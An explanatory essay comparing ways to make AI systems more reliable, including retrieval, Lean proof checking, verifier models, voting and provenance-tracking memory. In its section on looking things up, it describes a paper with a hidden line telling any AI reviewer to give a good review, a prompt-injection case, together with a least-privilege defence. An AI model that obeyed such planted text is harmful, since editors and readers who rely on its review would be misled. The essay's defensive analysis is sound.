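An airliner can be extremely safe even though none of its components is perfect, because several would have to fail together to cause a crash. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that AI agents should get their reliability in a similar way, mainly from how engineers divide up the work and limit what each part can do. In Nowaczyk's main example, an agent looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, a language model suggests a cause and a plan. Other programs check that each command has the right form and stays within set limits, try the plan in a simulation, and hand the case to a person if a check fails. The model may still give a false diagnosis, but it can do damage only if the other parts fail to stop it.

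Nowaczyk argues for a way of building agents but gives no measurements to show that it works. How much a design helps depends on which false statements it can stop.

### Looking things up

A system with retrieval turns a question into a search, adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and generates an answer from the question and the passages. Tools work similarly. The model writes a request, such as a sum or a database query, another program carries it out, and the system adds the result to the model's input.

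Retrieval can remove errors that come from missing or outdated knowledge. A model whose training data lacked Adam Kalai's birthday can still report it if a web page gives the date. A calculator removes slips in arithmetic, as long as the model enters the right calculation. If a shop takes 10% off a $100 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price, the coat costs $81. A model that enters 100 − 20 will get 80, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong price.

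Models sometimes answer even when the search finds nothing useful. Hintsanen gave GPT-4o-mini ten questions with passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer, and it answered three of them. When two sources contradicted each other, it gave a definite answer all ten times. Instructing it to abstain prevented both kinds of error in this small test. But much stronger models also rely on documents too readily. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 gave up most of its correct medical answers after seeing an outdated one.

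A source can also be false from the start. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers published in early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise began when AI writing tools were spreading, so the literature that later models search probably now contains some of earlier models' confabulations. A system can detect an invented reference by trying to open it, but it will have more trouble detecting the problem in a real paper whose conclusions depend on an invented one.

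Retrieved text may contain instructions. A published biomechanics paper had a line hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reviewer to give a good review. A language model receives such a line in the same string of tokens as the rest of its input. Nowaczyk recommends giving each tool only the permissions it needs, so that a model misled while reading a document can't, for example, also send an email. This limits the damage, but the model's answer may still be false.

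### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical claims allow a much stronger safeguard. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. It rejects any proof that fails this check, whether a careful mathematician or a confabulating model wrote it.

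This lets people rely on proofs that nobody could read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used the company's Claude model to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

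Checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept. The proof used a function that extracts a piece of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty text is the same as a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

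The proof depended on an extra assumption, that Lean's compiled code is correct, so the kernel wasn't at fault. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Anyone can see this assumption by listing the axioms the proof uses, so before trusting a proof from elsewhere, people should check its axioms as well as whether Lean accepts it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results were published without full verification. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI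 Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some results without Lean code could have problems.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs.

News reports of the withdrawal don't state whether any of the three had Lean code. Lean would reject a step that fails because of a wrong sign, so the faulty argument almost certainly hadn't passed the checker. But a paper can have valid Lean code and still contain a faulty written proof.

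OpenAI withdrew only three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%), but after one day few mathematicians had read the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the results that have no Lean version. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That seems right, because publishing verified and unverified manuscripts together left readers to find out which results a program had checked.

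### What a passed check guarantees

Lean can guarantee that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what somebody intended. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn that a green tick can certify the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the translation says "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will accept the very easy proof of that statement. Real mistranslations are subtler. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in the code.

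A passed check also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the code even though the written proof was wrong.

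Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In one lemma, the written proof limits the size of a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the Lean code needs five. The written result is therefore stronger than the one the code proves. They accept that the main theorem is correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. OpenAI replied, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, that its models may have found two different proofs.

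Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, because the language can be ambiguous. Like the other computability results, this rules out a program that always succeeds, but it doesn't show how often a program would make errors on ordinary papers.

Another dispute is about whether a checked theorem answers the question people cared about. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly rules out unless it comes with further properties. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept the proof.

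Still, proof checking greatly reduces how much people have to judge. A mathematician can't read 17 million lines, but the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, plus the definitions it uses. Outside mathematics and software verification, the guarantee covers much less. Lean can confirm that a museum has opened by ten if it opens at nine, but it can't confirm the opening time.

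### A second model as verifier

Where no proof is available, developers can have another model judge each answer and release only those it accepts. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu objects that this moves the problem from the answering model to the judging model. The judging model will also meet cases unlike those it was trained on, and it too can generalise wrongly.

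The objection is correct about learned detectors, but it doesn't apply to Lean's kernel, which checks every proof by the same fixed rules and doesn't need to generalise. Even a fallible detector can help a lot. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them false, and the verifier accepts 10% of the false answers and 95% of the true ones. The user then receives one false answer and about 86 true ones, so the error rate among the answers given falls from 10% to 1.2%. Xu accepts that detectors can reduce some kinds of error, and his argument refutes only the claim that they can remove all error.

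The calculation depends on the two models making different mistakes. If five of the ten false answers are misconceptions that both models learned from the same text, the verifier will accept all five. The error rate then falls only to about 6%.

Checking can also be easier than answering. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right with a single multiplication. A birthday can't be checked this way, because a verifier that has never seen the date can't recognise it any better than the first model could produce it. But if the verifier can consult a document that gives the date, it only has to compare the answer with the document.

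Models can now usefully check difficult work. Trail of Bits found the Lean bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether the Navier–Stokes lemma matched its Lean version, and in under four minutes it found the extra derivative in both the paper and the code. But they gave it a strong hint by naming the lemma and saying they suspected a mismatch. Individual successes also don't show how many errors a model misses or how often it raises false alarms.

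Unfamiliar questions remain a serious weakness. For example, the selector that Terven and colleagues trained was much less accurate on a second set of trivia questions.

Retries also raise the chance that a false answer gets through. Suppose the first model can't produce the correct answer and keeps generating false ones until the verifier accepts one. If each has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that the verifier accepts one within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A system with a fallible verifier therefore needs a limit on retries, after which it abstains.

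### Voting and redundancy

Several answerers can also check one another by voting. If three answerers are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. A wrong majority is often rarer still, because two wrong answerers outvote the third only if they give the same wrong answer.

Shared errors undo most of this gain. Suppose all three are wrong together on 0.5% of questions and their remaining errors are independent. Each is still wrong 1% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 0.5% of the time, 17 times as often as when all errors are independent. If all their errors are shared, voting does not reduce the error rate.

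Asking one model the same question three times is a weak form of redundancy. It removes answers that vary at random, such as DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai, because no date gets a majority. It doesn't remove errors that every attempt repeats, such as a popular misconception or a misreading. It also doesn't help when a model consistently follows one of two conflicting documents, as in Hintsanen's test.

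Engineers try to make errors independent by building the parts differently. Programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. But in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a million tests of 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. People tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and models trained on largely the same text may well do so too.

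### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more, because one error ruins the solution.

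The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from faulty reasoning. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

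If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If errors are independent, raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. The table shows the result for 20 disks.

| Error rate of a single vote | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
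|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 97.6% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per move. Voting removes errors before the next step begins, so they don't compound over a long task.

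Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared errors by having the model make the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice. It got none of them wrong both times. This is encouraging but not very informative, because independent errors at a rate of one in 1,000 would produce only 0.01 such moves on average. The full run was a better test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened much more often when the researchers counted long and badly formatted answers. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The model therefore did make shared errors, and discarding long and badly formatted answers helped to control them.

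The puzzle suited the method unusually well:

- The researchers supplied the strategy, so no model had to work out how to solve the problem.
- The position of the disks and the previous move contained everything a call needed to know.
- Each step had one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program could count identical votes.
- The correct answers were known beforehand, so the researchers could measure error rates and choose the required lead before paying for the full run.
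- The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

Few open-ended tasks have these properties. A lawyer drafting a contract has no list of a million tiny steps, and two good clauses rarely match word for word. The method also needs the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model is wrong 60% of the time and always in the same way, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Larger steps also need more computation, which grows exponentially with the number of moves per step because whole sequences of moves have to match.

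A short program can solve the puzzle, so the solution has no practical value. The experiment established that unreliable parts can carry out a known procedure with extreme reliability, but a person or a machine still has to find the procedure.

### Keeping several explanations

Voting helps with slips, but predictions often fail because the evidence fits more than one explanation and the system has adopted the wrong one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes "Scientist AI", a design meant to address this problem. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. The system would have no goals of its own and would report probabilities rather than act.

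Suppose that a rover on another planet has to cross a sheet of ice, and that its data fit two explanations. With made-up numbers, there is a 60% chance that the ice is thick, in which case it will bear the rover 99% of the time, and a 40% chance that it is a thin crust, which will hold only 30% of the time. The overall chance that it holds is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 71%.

A system that kept only the more likely explanation would have reported 99%. The rover can then test the ice by pressing on it with its arm. Thick ice passes this test 95% of the time and thin crust 40%, so a pass raises the chance to about 84%. The system can therefore also work out which test is worth doing.

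Scientist AI is meant to treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, which might be because it is true, or because the writer was mistaken or lying. A base model doesn't distinguish between what was written and what is true when it learns to predict the next token. If Scientist AI worked as intended, it would prevent many of the confabulations that come from treating one plausible continuation as the truth. It could also check another AI's actions and block any whose probability of harm is too high.

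The probabilities can be badly wrong if the true explanation isn't among the theories, for example if the real danger is a hidden slope beneath the ice. There are also far too many possible theories to calculate the probabilities exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Xu's objection to learned detectors would apply to those estimates. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the estimates closer to the correct values, but their paper is a research plan and doesn't test a complete system.

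### Remembering where a belief came from

A system that learns after its release needs a memory, which can preserve false statements as well as true ones. An agent might guess a customer's address, store the guess, and retrieve it a month later as a fact. Nowaczyk therefore recommends keeping temporary notes separate from lasting knowledge, and recording where each item came from and how recent it is.

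These records are most useful when something turns out to be wrong. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system", which stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws a belief when its reasons fail. For example, one of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts contained the sign error, and two others used its construction. A system that had learned all three separately would have had to find the problem three times. With a record of dependencies, it could have marked the other two as doubtful as soon as it found the error.

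Records of sources also prevent double counting. If ten news sites copy one press release, a system that ignores where claims come from will count ten confirmations. A program should make these records when the system reads a document, since a model asked for its sources afterwards may invent them. Retraction Watch describes an education journal's editorial, retracted in November, in which at least nine of the 31 references named articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or author.

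The measured gains are still modest. Fan and colleagues' memory system, which records dependencies, still got most questions about revised facts wrong. Even a perfect record shows only what the system's answer is based on. If an answer's only source is wrong and nobody corrects it, the system will keep giving a false answer and citing the source accurately.

### A logic for insufficient knowledge

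Pei Wang's reasoning program NARS builds records of evidence into its logic, through the frequency and confidence that it gives each belief.

When NARS combines two beliefs about the same statement, it adds up their evidence. Suppose one report describes ten swans, all white, and another describes five swans, one of them black. Together they give 14 white swans out of 15, so the frequency of "swans are white" is about 0.93 and the confidence is 15/16, or about 0.94. NARS also records which observations each belief rests on. If both reports might include the same swans, it doesn't add up their evidence.

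In NARS, confidence falls as a chain of reasoning gets longer, whereas a language model's prose can sound just as certain after ten doubtful steps. When NARS deduces a conclusion from two premises, it multiplies their frequencies to get the new frequency, then multiplies that by both confidences to get the new confidence. If "swans are birds" has a frequency of 1 and "birds fly" has a frequency of 0.9, each with a confidence of 0.9, then "swans fly" gets a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.73. After a chain of ten premises, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the confidence is only about 0.35.

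NARS is also designed to work with limited time. It divides its effort among tasks by priority, gives the best answer it has found so far, and revises that answer if it finds a better one.

This design largely removes assertions without evidence, as long as the program that reports its conclusions also reports the confidence assigned to them. Its generalisations can still be false, as "all swans are white" was. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu hopes that errors in a logical system will at least make sense to people, who can see which evidence led to them. That would make the errors easier to correct.

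The main drawback of NARS is that its practical range is much narrower than a large language model's. Researchers have tried it on reasoning puzzles, simple games and traffic monitoring. A language model could translate ordinary sentences into NARS's logic, but the system would then depend on faithful translations, which is also the main weakness of using Lean.

### Which design suits which claim

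The table compares the designs on four kinds of claim. A "new observation" is something nobody has recorded before, such as the state of the ice in front of the rover.

A system that combines them must also recognise what kind of claim it is making. "The bridge is open tomorrow" may look like a documented fact if the system has found a timetable, but it is a prediction that a storm could make false. If the system relies on retrieval alone, it will state it with more confidence than the evidence justifies, even though every component has worked as designed.

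| Design | Mathematical claim | Documented fact | New observation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and tools | Exact if the model sets up the right calculation | Very effective if the source is correct and current | Needs a sensor or a test, since a search finds nothing | Supplies data but not the outcome |
| Proof checker | Nearly complete protection if the formal statement is faithful | Checks inferences from the fact, not the fact itself | No help with the observation itself | Shows only that the prediction follows from its assumptions |
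| Second model as verifier | Helpful where checking is easier than solving | Helpful if it can consult the source | Limited without separate access to the evidence | Can catch bad reasoning but not surprises |
| Voting | Removes random slips | Removes random slips but keeps shared misconceptions | Helpful if separate sensors fail independently | Reduces random variation but keeps shared assumptions |
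| Several explanations with probabilities | Can give odds on unproved claims | Helps when sources disagree | Helps to weigh possible causes and choose tests | The most suitable design, if the true explanation is on the list |
| Source-tracking memory | Identifies results that depend on a failed proof | Helps with outdated or withdrawn sources | Records when and how the system observed it | Identifies forecasts that need revising |
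| NARS | Offers little that a proof checker doesn't | Shows how much evidence supports the claim | Adjusts beliefs with each new case | Shows how weak the evidence is but can't prevent surprises |
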